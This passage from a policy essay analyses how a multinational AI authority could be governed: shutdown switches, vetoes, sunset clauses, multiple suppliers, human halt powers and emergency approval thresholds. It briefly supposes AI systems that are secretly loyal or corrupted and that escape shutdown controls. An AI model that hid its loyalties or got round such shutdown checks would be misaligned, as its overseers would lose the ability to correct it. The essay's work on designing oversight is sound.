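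Only the national blocs would keep much power to obstruct the director, through the switches, the data centres on their territory and the supply of new chips. He could weaken that power, and lower the hazard with each step, by stockpiling chips, building capacity in friendly countries and asking for fewer switches, reasonably arguing that each is a target for saboteurs.

The reply fails for this design. The members' disagreements might delay the director for some years, but their power to disrupt would probably fade faster than in any of the other cases, and nothing obvious would keep it from disappearing. The verdict would improve if the systems refused any coercive order that several blocs had not approved, and if those blocs had confirmed, through their own tests on hardware they controlled, that a shutdown works. Both conditions are necessary, because joint approval does not help if the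 systems are secretly loyal, and a bloc will not use a shutdown switch if it never learns that it should.

### What it costs to keep factions strong

Besides letting holdouts demand favours at each renewal, sunset clauses can undermine agreements that are valuable only because they outlast the uncertainty in which people made them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of two great powers with equal chances of dominating the future. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power cares equally about every tenfold gain, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a certain 100 units, so a guaranteed 5,000 each is far better for both. But if the guarantee expires after one of them has pulled ahead, the winner has no reason to renew it, and the agreement fails to protect the loser.

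A charter could handle this by having the power to inspect, seize or attack expire on a fixed date, while letting each member's share of the income last much longer. Somebody would still have to make a dominant member pay the others their shares.

Forethought would address that problem by keeping the parties roughly in balance as they grow, so that no single breach can be decisive and each can retaliate against small ones. It points to the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences, which deliberately kept both sides vulnerable. Founders of a joint project could likewise agree not to protect their data centres against one another's switches, but a hostile outsider or a thief may find the same weak points.

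Using several AI suppliers would make it harder to corrupt every system at once. Forethought recommends this for armed forces, along with a rule that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, so adding a second independent developer to a joint project could cost nearly as much again. The developers could also start racing each other, which the project was meant to end. A cheaper version would have one company build the main system and give others enough computing power to build separate systems for auditing it.

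Term limits are comparatively easy to adopt, but they remove good leaders along with bad ones. In an automated authority, they also mean that a new director with a few months' experience knows much less than the systems, which hold a record of everything his predecessors did. He then risks depending on the systems' advice about what the charter allows him to do.

Giving human officers the power to halt action would slow the authority down, perhaps more than any other measure. Forethought expects that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day, so the systems could lose that much work while an officer spends a day reviewing a request. Members will want to let routine requests through automatically, and soon the officers may see only what the systems classify as unusual. To keep the officers useful, the charter would have to let them pick cases at random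 and stop work without first proving that something is wrong.

### When a safe body is too slow

Suppose the agency learns that someone is secretly training a forbidden system and may finish in three weeks. Under MIRI's draft, a state has five days to answer an inquiry, and the Council must then approve an inspection by consensus. If the site is in China or the United States, the host can refuse. The draft lets states act alone in an emergency, so a deadlock would probably lead one nuclear power to attack a laboratory in another, followed by a review of whether the attack was justified.

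The people most afraid of an AI catastrophe want few decision-makers, because they think even a perfect set of vetoes is no use if the catastrophe happens while members are voting. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement is most responsive when as few parties as possible are needed to change it. Forethought worries that a bureaucratic project could fall behind competitors, or be incompetent enough to lose control of its own AI. An early monopoly also has a safety benefit, because a project without close rivals can pause for months at a crucial point.

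The argument against emergency powers is that they are the usual way to lose the vetoes. Someone can always describe an urgent threat, and the evidence will often be secret. Rashly giving one director command of an overwhelmingly powerful AI could be as irreversible as failing to stop a dangerous laboratory. Both sides fear an irreversible mistake, so appealing to caution can't settle the disagreement.

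The conflict is less severe than it looks, because more division does not always slow the authority down. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of nine founders has an 80 percent chance of approving a sound emergency order in time and a 20 percent chance of approving an abusive one, and that they judge independently.

| Who must approve | Sound order passes | Abusive order passes |
|---|---|---|
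| One founder, named in advance | 80% | 20% |
| Any five of nine | 98% | 2% |
| Any six of nine | 91% | 0.3% |
| All nine | 13% | About 1 in 2 million |

Requiring five or six founders to approve works better on both counts than relying on one, because no single founder's absence or mistake decides the outcome. Requiring unanimity would ruin the body. The advantage shrinks if the founders rely on the same intelligence reports or follow Washington, so each should receive the evidence directly.

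A charter can also make it easier to stop things than to start them. MIRI's draft does this for training runs, which need two approvals to begin but which the agency can pause if its findings are alarming. This approach doesn't work for stopping an outsider, since that takes force, the power that members most need to control. A short emergency order is a reasonable compromise here. Perhaps three founders could authorise the seizure of one named site for thirty days, after which the order would lapse unless six agreed to extend it. The charter would have to forbid the same three from reissuing the order after it lapsed.

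Intelsat handled deadlock differently. For some decisions, if the committee had not agreed after sixty days, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely. This rule is sensible for buying satellites, but an advanced AI system might do five or more years' worth of thinking in sixty days, so an AI authority would need a far shorter delay. The rule is also unsuitable for coercive powers, because a majority could wait for the threshold to drop.

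An authority that is becoming too slow shows visible delays before any disaster happens. Inspectors arrive after the chips have been moved, and developers release systems before the authority has ruled on them. Members begin to share warnings privately because they no longer expect a decision. The most serious sign is that a member prepares to act alone and other members approve.

A body that is becoming too unified tends to run smoothly. Members extend emergency orders without debate, postpone the conference on the definitive charter, and let one supplier build both the main system and the tools for checking it. Founders stop testing their switches because tests are burdensome and the last one worked.

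One failure can also lead to the other. Members tired of deadlock may give the director a standing power to act, and then be unable to agree on taking it back. If the authority is too slow, it should therefore lower the number of approvals required from nine to six and leave the director's powers unchanged.
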